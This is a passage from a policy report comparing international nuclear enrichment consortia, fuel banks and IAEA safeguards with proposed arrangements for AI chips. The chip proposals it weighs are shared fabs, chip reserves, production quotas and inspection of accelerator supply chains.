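The multinational plants that governments did build had more modest aims. By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing the gas centrifuge. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an independent expert group's report that specialists usually call INFCIRC/640, any of them could have supplied its own reactors, but not at a competitive price. An enrichment plant in Germany would also have been politically contentious, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint plant in the Netherlands.

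The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each government to an equal share in the joint companies and forbids them to exploit centrifuges commercially except through those companies. A Joint Committee controls exports of technology, equipment and enriched uranium, decides on security rules, and approves the sites of major plants. Each government has one vote on the committee, and every decision must be unanimous. A government whose customers need more enriched uranium can require the companies to expand, provided it pays any of the cost that the others will not.

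Each government in Urenco can block an export, a power that the minority owners of TSMC's fab in Dresden do not appear to have. Managers run the business, and the governments' Committee stays out of commercial decisions. The expert group thought this separation was a main reason for Urenco's success.

Equal ownership did not last. In 1974 the partners agreed to keep developing their centrifuge designs separately, having already spent heavily on them. They also disagreed about when to build new plants, so the host country's share of each plant rose to two-thirds and later to 90%. Through the 1980s each country could design and make centrifuges and run a plant by itself, so any of them could have left and still had a complete enrichment industry.

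Leaving Urenco became much harder in 1993, when the company reorganised as a single business and concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. This division of work now restrains the partners more than their shareholdings do. A member can still withdraw on a year's notice and could keep the plant on its territory running, but it would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one.

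Urenco has also taken its centrifuges abroad without handing over the designs. It owns a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, where Americans have no access to the technology, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. France uses the same technology under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff. Urenco and the French nuclear fuel company Orano each own half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges for both. Urenco says the French and American treaties extend Almelo's conditions to the two countries.

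The partners have less control over one another than over outsiders. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel "for defence purposes", meaning for its submarines, which run on weapon-grade uranium. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint companies from making weapon-grade uranium for weapons but does not mention submarines. It also does not stop Britain, which already has nuclear weapons, from building a separate military plant.

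The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that Britain's partners have no explicit treaty power to refuse it the centrifuges. The Netherlands, Germany or France could try to block the sale through its representatives in the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), but that would be an internal company matter that the public might never hear about. The Dutch foreign minister has told parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate.

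### Eurodif and Angarsk

Eurodif kept the technology in one country from the start. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for a single plant in France, and each was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. The plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers more than a thousand times, and only France knew how to make the barriers.

A 1977 American document, which FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes, gives France 28% of the shares, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. Iran's indirect stake was therefore

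0.40 × 25% = 10%.

Iran also lent $1 billion for the plant's construction. After the revolution of 1979, the new government abandoned most of the shah's reactor programme and no longer needed the uranium. Iran eventually recovered most of its investment, but when it wanted fuel again, France did not supply any, and Iran's shares gave it no way to make France deliver. The Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Transformations in the Uranium Enrichment Market and the Future of Global Energy* describes this as Iran's exclusion from Eurodif. It argues that this episode and the collapse of a 2009 deal to fuel a research reactor in Tehran convinced Iran's leaders that they could not rely on foreign suppliers.

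Italy had the opposite problem, because its reactor programme slowed but it still had to take and pay for nearly a quarter of the output. As Italy and Iran reduced their commitments, the French share grew and the plant became less multinational.

The expert group nonetheless considered Eurodif a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of weapons, because the partners never handled the sensitive technology. Belgium, Italy and Spain did not go on to build commercial enrichment plants, although nobody can know whether they would have without Eurodif. The group thought the model would attract only countries that wanted fuel and had little interest in managing a plant. It also noted as a weakness that when France decided to replace the barriers with centrifuges, the other shareholders had money at stake but had to trust the French assessment of the risks, because they could not examine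 the new technology. The old plant stopped production in May 2012, according to the French nuclear safety authority ASNR.

Russia adopted a similar model in 2007, when it founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre with Kazakhstan at Angarsk. Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Russia kept 70% and the other three members took 10% each. Members get access to Russian enrichment services, but Russia keeps its centrifuge technology secret. The other three were close to Russia when they joined, and their reactors or uranium mines tied them to its nuclear industry. Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its stake in the centre did not protect its fuel supply against that break.

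| Arrangement | Owners | Operator | Who has the technology | Claim on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco in Europe | British and Dutch states, two German utilities | Urenco, with multinational management | The partners, through Urenco and ETC | Customers in member countries can require expansion if their side pays |
| Urenco in New Mexico | Urenco | Urenco | ETC and its owners; the host has no access | Customers buy by contract |
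| Eurodif | Five countries' nuclear bodies | France | France | In proportion to investment |
| Angarsk | Russia 70%, three others 10% each | Russia | Russia | Members' access to enrichment services |

### What A. Q. Khan took

Urenco's worst failure happened at a subcontractor. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. Under the three governments' rules, a citizen of any other country needed the Joint Committee's permission to see confidential centrifuge information.

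FDO avoided asking for the Committee's approval by telling officials that Khan would do only metallurgical research and would see nothing secret enough to require it, according to a Dutch government inquiry recounted in Albright's *Peddling Peril*. Khan's clearance covered low-level Dutch information but not British or German secrets. Urenco later replied in *Nuclear Engineering International* that the Dutch government had given him the necessary clearance, but this was not the permission that the three governments had agreed to require.

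Khan soon saw far more than his clearance allowed. He knew German and Dutch, and in 1974 FDO sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German documents. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarises a British government file, reports that he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He also took documents home, where his wife, who had no clearance, translated some of them. In mid-1975 he asked an FDO photographer, Frits Veerman, to photograph centrifuge drawings at his house, according to an official review posted by the Dutch government's publication service, Officiële bekendmakingen.

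By the time Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, he had detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges, the CNOR and SNOR, and of the German G2. He had also learned about a more advanced Dutch model and probably a newer German one. He knew which European companies made the parts, and this was essential because Pakistani industry could not produce the special metals or the precise components. Pakistan based its first centrifuge on a Dutch design and its second on the G2.

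Urenco's designs then spread to Iran, where inspectors in 2003 found a large enrichment programme based on them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Iran had no stake in Urenco, and the stake it had held in Eurodif had not given it that company's technology. Like Khan, agents of Iraq stole Urenco technology, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013).

The Dutch authorities had several warnings before Khan left. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat asked a company for a type of frequency converter that another firm had developed specially for Urenco. That autumn, the Pakistani embassy in Brussels ordered equipment with specifications from a particular UCN report. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work and the security service watched him, but nobody arrested him. The economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, was mainly worried that American or Japanese competitors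 would get Urenco's secrets.

The Netherlands did not tell its partners about Khan for years. The British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that nobody had asked the Joint Committee to clear Khan or told it that he had left (Hansard, 1979). Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after the story had reached the press. Pakistan had meanwhile been buying frequency converters and other parts in Europe, and Britain did not control exports of the converters until November 1978. It might have acted sooner if it had known that someone had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

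The partnership made the theft worse in one respect, because without it FDO probably would not have had German designs. The expert group expected employees from different countries to watch one another. That is plausible inside a joint plant, but FDO was a Dutch firm that the other partners did not supervise. The three governments wrote the security rules together, but each enforced them on its own territory, so Britain and Germany depended on the Dutch to report an embarrassing mistake. A foreign-owned company would have had the same weakness if it gave its subcontractors the same freedom.

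### Inspecting a plant without learning its design

IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so both the owners of an enrichment plant and the Agency want to keep them away from centrifuge designs. Inspectors can do much of their work outside the centrifuge halls, by weighing and sampling the steel cylinders of uranium that enter and leave the plant.

Suppose an operator feeds in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It declares 12.3 tonnes of reactor fuel material enriched to 4% and 87.7 tonnes of waste that still contains 0.25%. The first holds about 492 kilograms of uranium-235 and the second about 219, and

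492 + 219 = 711.

The centrifuges cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so a shortfall larger than the measurement error suggests that some is missing. (In practice a little also remains in the pipes.)

These accounts would not reveal an operator who brought in undeclared uranium or secretly made highly enriched material. To detect that, inspectors need to enter the centrifuge halls. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, they can make unannounced visits to the halls at short notice. They look for unexpected changes, measure radiation from the pipes, check seals, and wipe surfaces for particles of uranium, none of which requires knowing what is inside a centrifuge. A few particles enriched well above 5% would be evidence of misuse.

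The method works only at plants the inspectors know about. The expert group estimated that enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb would fit in a large conference room. Even at a known plant, an operator that expelled the inspectors might need only a few months to produce that material. A multinational plant reduces the number of sites to watch, and a government that seized it would have to confront the other owners as well as the IAEA. However, owning part of one does not stop a government from building another plant in secret, and the expert group listed parallel programmes among the risks.

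### A consortium for Iran

For two decades, negotiators have tried to use shared enrichment to settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Around 2006 Russia offered Iran a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil. Iran would have had to give up enrichment at home but could have kept some other parts of the fuel industry. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes Iran's response as mixed, and the venture never began.

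The idea of multinational enrichment came up again in the spring of 2025, when the United States and Iran discussed a regional consortium that might include Arab states. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The United States wanted enrichment on Iranian soil to end, but Iran would accept partners only if enrichment continued there. In June Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

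The Washington Institute considered several forms a consortium could take. In one, Iran would turn imported ore into uranium gas and send it abroad for enrichment, which would leave it dependent on foreign supply again. In another, foreigners would run a black-box plant inside Iran, within reach of a government that Washington thinks might seize it.

A black box would also be less effective in Iran than in New Mexico, because Iranian engineers already know how to build centrifuges. It could protect newer designs, but it could not stop Iran from using its own. The expert group had suggested that Urenco's model suits partners with their own know-how and Eurodif's suits those without it. Iran now has that know-how, but the United States would not trust it with the rights that Urenco's partners have.

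Talks resumed in February 2026. Iranian officials reportedly suggested pausing enrichment for up to three years and forming a regional consortium to make fuel plates for use in Iran (Tiền Phong, *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga*). Iran's foreign minister denied having offered a pause. VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium* relays a Guardian report of discussions about linking Iran's own enrichment to an international consortium, though Iranian sources insisted nobody had raised the idea. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

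The talks since then seem to have concentrated on the existing stock of uranium. In April the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said that Tehran had agreed to dilute 450 kilograms of it through a consortium inside Iran, with American and Saudi participation, but that Washington had backed out (Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026)). This would have been a much smaller task than running a shared enrichment plant for decades. In June President Trump accepted dilution inside Iran, under UN inspectors, as one possible solution, according to an Axios report relayed in Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026).

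*Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported on 25 September that Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. This was a large concession because Iranian officials had repeatedly refused to let the material leave the country. The offer would remove the uranium nearest to weapons grade but would not settle who may enrich more. Nearly two decades after the Russian offer, the two sides had still not agreed on where a shared plant should be or who would control it.

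### From centrifuges to chip factories

Urenco's division of work among countries may be its most useful lesson for shared fabs. The chip industry already spreads its work across more countries than Urenco does, so a government that seized a jointly owned fab would have the building but lose the fab's suppliers. Black-box plants are also realistic, since TSMC's partners in Dresden will own a share of a factory whose process belongs to TSMC, much as Eurodif's shareholders owned a share of a plant whose diffusion barriers belonged to France.

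The enrichment companies also lasted because their owners wanted cheaper or more secure fuel. Neither Urenco nor Eurodif was founded mainly to prevent proliferation. A shared fab would likewise need customers who wanted its chips, whatever its owners' safety goals.

Know-how is harder to steal from an advanced chip fab than from a centrifuge program. Khan could carry much of what Pakistan needed in drawings and a list of suppliers. A fab's process has hundreds of steps, and thousands of employees and outside engineers each know a part of it. They also keep adjusting it, so written instructions soon go out of date. But leaks are harder to stop when so many people hold the knowledge, because each person who leaves may help a competitor solve a particular problem. A committee of governments could have vetted the few foreigners who worked on centrifuges in 1972, but it could not vet everyone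 who changes jobs in the chip industry.

A share in a fab also loses value faster than a share in an enrichment plant. Eurodif's plant ran for more than thirty years and its product never went out of date. Nvidia replaces its accelerators every year or two, and its best chips periodically move to a newer manufacturing process. The partners in a shared fab would have to keep paying for new equipment or accept that the fab would stop making competitive accelerators. In a black-box fab, only the technology supplier could judge whether each new process was likely to work, which is the problem Eurodif's shareholders had with centrifuges.

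Inspectors would also find chips harder to account for than uranium. They could count the wafers entering a fab and the chips leaving it, but some chips on every wafer are defective, and companies keep the proportion secret. It also changes as engineers improve the process. An operator could report working chips as defective and sell them. To catch this, inspectors would need test results that TSMC would not want a competitor's government to see.

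Finally, Urenco had a wider treaty to build on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect the day after the three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo, and the IAEA already existed to carry out inspections. The partners could therefore adopt an established rule against helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Governments that shared a fab would first have to agree on which uses of AI to forbid, then create an inspectorate and persuade their customers to let its inspectors in. Their rules would also be much less clear than Urenco's, which still allowed for Britain's submarine fuel.

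## Guaranteed supply, reserves and production limits

Governments could stockpile chips so that a country that follows the rules can still get accelerators if its supplier cuts it off. They could also buy chips and withhold them to slow the growth of everyone's compute. Nuclear suppliers have tried guaranteeing reactor fuel through reserves, and their experience is a useful guide to doing the same with chips. For chips, withholding supply is still only a proposal, as is the simpler idea of capping factory output.

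### Fuel banks

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad risks an embargo. Georgia Tech's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank* treats this risk as a hidden addition to the price of foreign fuel. If the addition is large enough, a domestic enrichment plant can look worthwhile even though a newcomer would struggle to match the market price. A guaranteed supply removes this hidden cost and therefore the best civilian argument for building a plant.

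The IAEA's own fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for it in 2006 on condition that others gave $100 million, according to Rauf (2015), who used to coordinate the IAEA's work on the project. The United States, the EU, the UAE, Kuwait and Norway provided the rest. The uranium arrived in late 2019 and is enough for about three reactor reloads, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 a year.

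The IAEA sets five conditions for a withdrawal. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to get fuel from the market, another government or anyone else. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's latest annual report must have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and the agency's Board of Governors must not be considering any safeguards issue about the country. The country then pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only to fuel power reactors. The Director General decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the Board informed.

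Russia keeps a further 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk, and the IAEA values it at about $250 million. Russia pays for storage and safeguards, and the buyer pays the market price. The Director General can arrange a sale without asking the Board each time. Russia would then hand the uranium to the IAEA at the port of St Petersburg, and the IAEA would immediately pass it to the buyer, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

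The American reserve is the largest, but the US government has kept full control of it. It holds about 230 tonnes, which the Department of Energy made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. Only American companies can buy from it, though they may resell to foreign reactors if the State Department agrees and the customer has "good nonproliferation credentials", a phrase that the notice in the Federal Register (2011) does not define. American reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of fuel uranium a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The reserve would therefore keep them going for

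230 ÷ 2,000 × 52 ≈ 6 weeks.

In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, which still met about a fifth of American demand that year. Companies could get waivers until the end of 2027 if they had no viable alternative. The Department of Energy (2024) said it would not count its own reserve as an alternative, and it has since granted waivers to the fuel company Centrus. This is consistent with keeping the reserve as a last resort, but also suggests a foreign utility should not expect it to open early in a crisis.

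The nuclear fuel banks have had little or no use. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant in Oskemen, nobody had requested the IAEA's uranium since the bank opened. The Russian reserve was already full but had no known customers when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* appeared. However, a fuel bank can reassure countries that never draw on it, so a fairer test is whether any country dropped a plan to enrich uranium.

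### Why the banks changed few plans

It is hard to find a country that gave up uranium enrichment because a fuel bank guaranteed its supply. The UAE gave up enrichment, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the bank in Kazakhstan had any uranium. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, which run small enrichment plants, voted against the Russian reserve.

Most countries seldom worry about the supply cutoffs that nuclear fuel banks insure against. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) estimates that about 80% of nuclear energy comes from countries that have enrichment plants or a share in a multinational one. Most of the others are content with a market that has several reliable suppliers. Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, thought it very unlikely that every supplier would refuse a customer, but told World Nuclear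 News (*Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*) that some countries worry about it a great deal.

Iran had stronger reason to worry, because it never received fuel for its stake in Eurodif. But the IAEA's Board has had Iran's safeguards record under consideration for most of the time since 2003, so Iran would have failed the bank's conditions. The bank therefore cannot reassure a country that expects to fail those conditions.

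Many countries without enrichment plants also distrusted the offer. According to Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, their main fears were that the schemes would erode their treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology, deny them advanced technology in the name of non-proliferation, create a supplier cartel, and prove unreliable anyway. Nearly all the proposals came from current or would-be suppliers. In June 2009 several members of the IAEA's Board blocked two of them. The Board usually works by consensus, but that November Russia forced a vote on its reserve and won, with eight countries against and three abstaining.

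The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American plan from 2006, had given these countries reason to be suspicious. A few supplier states would provide fuel and take it back after use, and the other members would give up enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel). South Africa declined to join because it would have had to export its uranium and buy it back enriched. Critics warned that countries might start enriching early to count as suppliers. The Obama administration halted plans for reprocessing plants in the United States and turned the partnership into a discussion forum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

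Under a related proposal described by the Hoover Institution, the IAEA would have considered whether a country had chosen not to pursue sensitive fuel work before helping it. Governments dropped this test from the fuel banks they eventually set up, and the IAEA explicitly promised that the banks would not reduce anyone's rights (Rajaraman, 2012). But ElBaradei, the Director General who championed the banks, had presented assured supply as the first of three steps. The last step would put every enrichment plant under multilateral control, so a government that objected to it had reason to resist assured supply too.

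### Designing a chip bank

The proposals to supply chips in return for safety commitments do not protect buyers if the supplier cuts them off for unrelated reasons. A chip bank could protect them, but its designers would have to decide what it holds, who may draw on it and what triggers a release.

The simplest reserve is a warehouse of accelerators, but a country could not use them immediately because they need servers, networking and a data centre with enough power. Nuclear fuel banks have a similar problem, since they hold uranium in a form that no reactor can burn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that Russia's proposal for such a bank did not specify who would turn the uranium into fuel.

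The bank could instead hold compute that is already running. It would lease part of several data centres and could transfer that capacity to a member within days. The operator could then cut off a member that broke the rules, but the host government could also cut off access for its own reasons. As a third option, the bank could hold a place in the production queue, which would entitle it to buy chips that have not yet been made.

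The bank could adapt the IAEA's conditions for membership. A country might need a law on frontier AI, a recent finding by inspectors that it enforces that law, and no open case before the bank's board. It would pay the replacement cost and agree not to resell the chips or rent them to excluded users. The IAEA could base its conditions on safeguards reports it already wrote every year, whereas a chip bank would first need a new inspectorate. The bank should probably not require members to give up chip-making, since a similar demand did much to discredit the nuclear partnership and few members could build a leading fab anyway.

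The conditions for releasing a reserve are harder to write. An early draft for the IAEA's fuel bank covered only disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations", so the Director General would have had to judge a supplier's motives, and the Carnegie Endowment (2009) urged the Board to seek clarification before endorsing the plan. The final conditions are mainly that a country is missing fuel and cannot buy it elsewhere, both of which outsiders can check.

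Even that test would fail for chips, because nearly every customer is waiting during a shortage. The bank could instead compare customers, releasing supply if a member's paid order was 120 days late while the seller had filled orders that others placed later. It might also release supply if a government had refused or revoked the export licence. In either case, inspectors must have found no breach. An auditor would need access to the sellers' delivery records, which they would be reluctant to show.

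### A stock of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose the bank had bought 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s at the end of 2025. The B300's TPP is about 3.4 times that of the H100, which came out roughly three years earlier. Since

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4,

the power of Nvidia's leading chip has grown by about 50% a year. (This is a rough rate, because TPP ignores memory.) If it continues, the stock will match only 100,000 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67,000 of the newest chips after one year, and fewer each year after that.

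The stock shrinks much faster relative to a leading developer's compute, because the developer buys more chips as well as better ones. At the start, 100,000 B300s would have equalled about 340,000 H100s, or a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the time. The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025.

| Years in storage | Number of newest chips with the same power | Share of OpenAI's compute |
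|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 67,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 44,000 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.3% |

A university or health service could still use the stored chips for years, but after two years they would give a country very little insurance against falling behind.

Uranium keeps its value much better than chips do. As Rauf explains, low-enriched uranium does not deteriorate in storage, and a reactor's next reload needs much the same fuel as its last. Chip customers also want to keep growing, while a reactor operator needs only enough fuel to keep running, so a chip bank would have to hold more each year to offer the same protection.

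The chip bank would also cost far more than the IAEA's bank. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, the stock would cost $4 billion, not including servers. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the IAEA's bank and run it until 2036. The chip bank could recover some of its money by renting the accelerators out, but it would then have to end its customers' access in an emergency.

### Why a claim on future output may work better

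The bank could avoid this aging by paying chipmakers for the right to buy 25,000 of their newest accelerators in any quarter when the trigger is met. In other quarters, the chipmakers would sell those chips to their usual customers, so no factory would stand idle. After three years, this right would still provide up to 100,000 current chips a year, while the stored chips would be equivalent to 30,000.

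Companies already reserve capacity with deposits and long contracts. The bank would be buying an option, and chipmakers would charge for it because they might have to disappoint other customers at short notice. The claim would have to cover high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as well as processors. Delivery would also be slow, since a finished accelerator ships about four months after its processor leaves the fab. The bank might therefore do better to lease enough compute to supply a member for the first few months and rely on its claim after that.

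A claim on future chips is weak because the supplier must honour it just when relations with the customer have broken down. Chips already stored abroad avoid part of this problem because they have left the factory, although the law of the supplier's country may still apply to them.

### Would the supplier keep its promise?

Britain's contribution to nuclear fuel assurance is a guarantee rather than a supply of uranium. Since 2011, the government has offered a guarantee that it will not interrupt enrichment contracts for political reasons while the customer meets the IAEA's conditions. Harvey calls this an "enrichment bond" in *From Theory to Reality*. A chip version would be an export licence that the supplier's government promises in advance to grant. It would cost almost nothing to set up, but its value would depend entirely on whether customers believed the promise.

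Recent American policy gives buyers little reason to trust a promise of supply. A cloud company in Singapore faced the prospect of a national quota in January 2025. That prospect disappeared in May, but since November 2026 the company has generally needed a licence for any advanced accelerator. Some of the changes helped buyers, so the policy has been unpredictable more than steadily stricter. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and these rules have sometimes lasted only months. Even a buyer that trusted the current president would have to give less weight to any promise that rested on a regulation.

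Fuel customers made the same complaint. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, tightened its guidelines on enrichment technology. Ta (2012) cited this change and asked who could assure developing countries that suppliers would not change their policies again.

A chip reserve would be a more credible guarantee if supplier states consented to releases in advance. When the IAEA was preparing to buy uranium for its bank, some supplier states wanted a veto over where the uranium went next. The agency's staff objected that a bank whose suppliers could block a withdrawal would not be a credible guarantee. Russia had already authorised the IAEA to pass on uranium from Angarsk. American law creates a similar veto over chips, because moving an advanced accelerator from a reserve in one country to a customer in another can require a new US licence. The US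 government could remove this obstacle by licensing all qualifying releases when the chips enter the bank.

Kazakhstan is landlocked and sends most of its nuclear exports through Russia, so Russia signed an agreement with the IAEA not to interfere with the bank's shipments. A chip bank that relied on a claim would need comparable promises from Taiwan, South Korea and the other countries in the production chain.

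A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo than a regulation, though either would probably contain an exception for national security. The supplier could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. This would deter casual interference, but if the supplier broke its promise anyway, the customer would receive cash, which may not buy chips during a shortage. US law lets the government require American companies to fill its orders first, so a guarantee would have to prevent such orders from displacing the bank's claim.

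The US government would lose leverage by accepting these limits. It has used chip exports to obtain investment and diplomatic help, but under a binding guarantee it could cut off a member only after an independent body had found a breach of the safety rules. This restriction would make the guarantee valuable to buyers, and might also lead the government to refuse to offer it.

### Production quotas

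Governments could cap how much manufacturers produce each year, limiting compute without having to decide who deserves it. Sastry and colleagues (2024) discuss such a quota as a way to slow the growth of AI and give safety work time to catch up.

The quota would have to be set in terms of computing power. If it allowed ten million accelerators a year and each year's chips were 50% more powerful than the last, the compute produced annually would double in less than two years without anyone exceeding the limit. Even a fixed annual limit on total TPP would only slow the growth of installed compute. If the world's data centres began with two years' worth of permitted output, their compute would grow by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

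Governments would also have to choose which product to cap. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would mostly affect accelerators and would free production lines for ordinary memory.

Sastry and colleagues raise several objections to a production quota. It would raise the price of compute, which would most hurt buyers who already struggle to afford it. It would not help a government choose who gets chips, except by pricing some customers out. It would also discourage investment in new fabs, so output might take years to recover if governments later lifted the quota.

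They also expect chipmakers to oppose a production cap. Companies sometimes welcome limits on output because scarcity raises prices and can increase profits. But chip-making is so concentrated that the leading firms can probably set high prices already, so a cap would mostly reduce their sales. The shortage since then strengthens this argument. While demand far exceeds supply, a cap at today's output would barely raise prices at first, and it would hurt chipmakers most when new fabs opened. Governments subsidising those fabs would be spending taxpayers' money on capacity they had forbidden companies to use.

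A quota in only some producing countries would also send customers to the others. Chinese factories cannot yet replace TSMC, but a lasting quota would give them more time and more customers.

### A reserve that holds chips back

Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve" that avoids some of these problems. One government or a group of them would buy most or all of the best accelerators at market prices, so chipmakers would still have a reason to build fabs. The reserve would then sell or rent out the chips at the pace it considered safe, and could refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted. Countries would have a strong incentive to join if the reserve were the main or only source of advanced chips.

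In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If it decides AI is advancing somewhat too fast, each customer gets half of the chips they ordered in the previous six months, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps them for at least another six months. The reserve could also publish the safety measures it wants developers and governments to take before the next release.

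How much this slows things down depends on what happens to the stored half. The table assumes that customers order a million chips each period and that the reserve releases each batch after six months.

| Six-month period | Chips released from new orders | Chips released from storage | Total reaching customers | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
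| Second | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Third | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Customers get half as many chips in the first period and the full number in each later period, though half of those are six months old. The policy therefore delays supply only once. To hold growth down, the reserve would have to keep adding to its stock. At $40,000 a chip, stockpiling 500,000 chips would cost $20 billion, and adding another 500,000 every six months would cost $40 billion a year.

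Customers could also manipulate the rule. A company that expected to receive half its order could ask for twice as many chips as it wanted, and the reserve would pay for the surplus. Officials could prevent this by basing each customer's share on past purchases, but that would favour the companies that are already largest.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need a lot of money upfront and that the stored chips would lose value. The reserve's purchases would probably raise prices, although a buyer that large might negotiate a discount if the law allowed it. To recover some of the cost, governments could use the chips in the meantime for graphics, low-risk AI work or a joint international project. The reserve would not reduce the compute that developers already had, and better algorithms would still let them do more with it.

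Sastry and colleagues' most serious objection is that the reserve could give too much power to its member states, or to the few officials who ran it. Societies rarely let policymakers set the pace of an entire technical field. They compare the reserve with the US oil reserve, OPEC and central banks, which influence the supply of oil or money. But a reserve with a million spare accelerators could use them to train a frontier model, while a central bank gains no new ability from money it keeps out of circulation. Other governments would want inspectors in the reserve's data centres before they let it hold that many accelerators.

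## Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre

Governments would need to know how many accelerators each plant makes to enforce a production quota, and where those accelerators go afterwards to enforce a licence. Many plans for AI agreements assume that someone can supply this information. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three would send inspectors into fabs.

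### What inspectors would count

A company could alter its own records to hide some of its output, so inspectors would try to compare each count with another company's records.

| Stage | What inspectors count | What they compare it with | How chips could go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started and finished | Deliveries of blank wafers | The fab leaves some wafers out of its records |
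| Testing | Processors that pass on each wafer | Test results and scrap | The fab reports working processors as faulty |
| Memory | HBM stacks shipped | Stacks the packaging plant received | A supplier sells extra stacks as spares |
| Packaging | Finished accelerators | Processors and stacks used | The plant exaggerates its losses |
| Server assembly | Accelerators in each server | The chip company's deliveries | The assembler ships servers to a false customer |
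| Data centre | Accelerators installed and working | The assembler's shipping records | The operator resells chips or reports them broken |

The number of working processors, or yield, is the hardest to check. This number depends partly on what counts as working. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die switched on, so a die with a few faults can still become an H100. A die with more faults might go into a cheaper product. An agreement would have to specify which of these dies count toward a limit.

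### An invented example

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 processors, for a total of 600,000. The fab tells inspectors that 70% of them work, but 75% actually do.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 70% | 75% |
| Working processors | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Faulty processors | 180,000 | 150,000 |

The fab makes 30,000 processors a month, or 360,000 a year, that do not appear in its accounts. The wafer count would not reveal them, because the fab declared every wafer.

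Checking the scrap might expose the false count. The fab has declared 180,000 faulty processors but has only 150,000, so it would be 30,000 short if it had to hand over its scrap for destruction. It could make up the difference with scrap from earlier months, unless inspectors could match each die to the wafer it came from.

Memory shipments are a more independent check. If each accelerator carries six HBM stacks, the declared output requires 2.52 million stacks a month and the true output requires 2.7 million. The three memory makers' shipping records would therefore show 180,000 more stacks a month than the declared output requires. The packaging plant could claim that it ruined the extra stacks in assembly, but that would be a loss of nearly 7%, and inspectors could ask to see the ruined parts.

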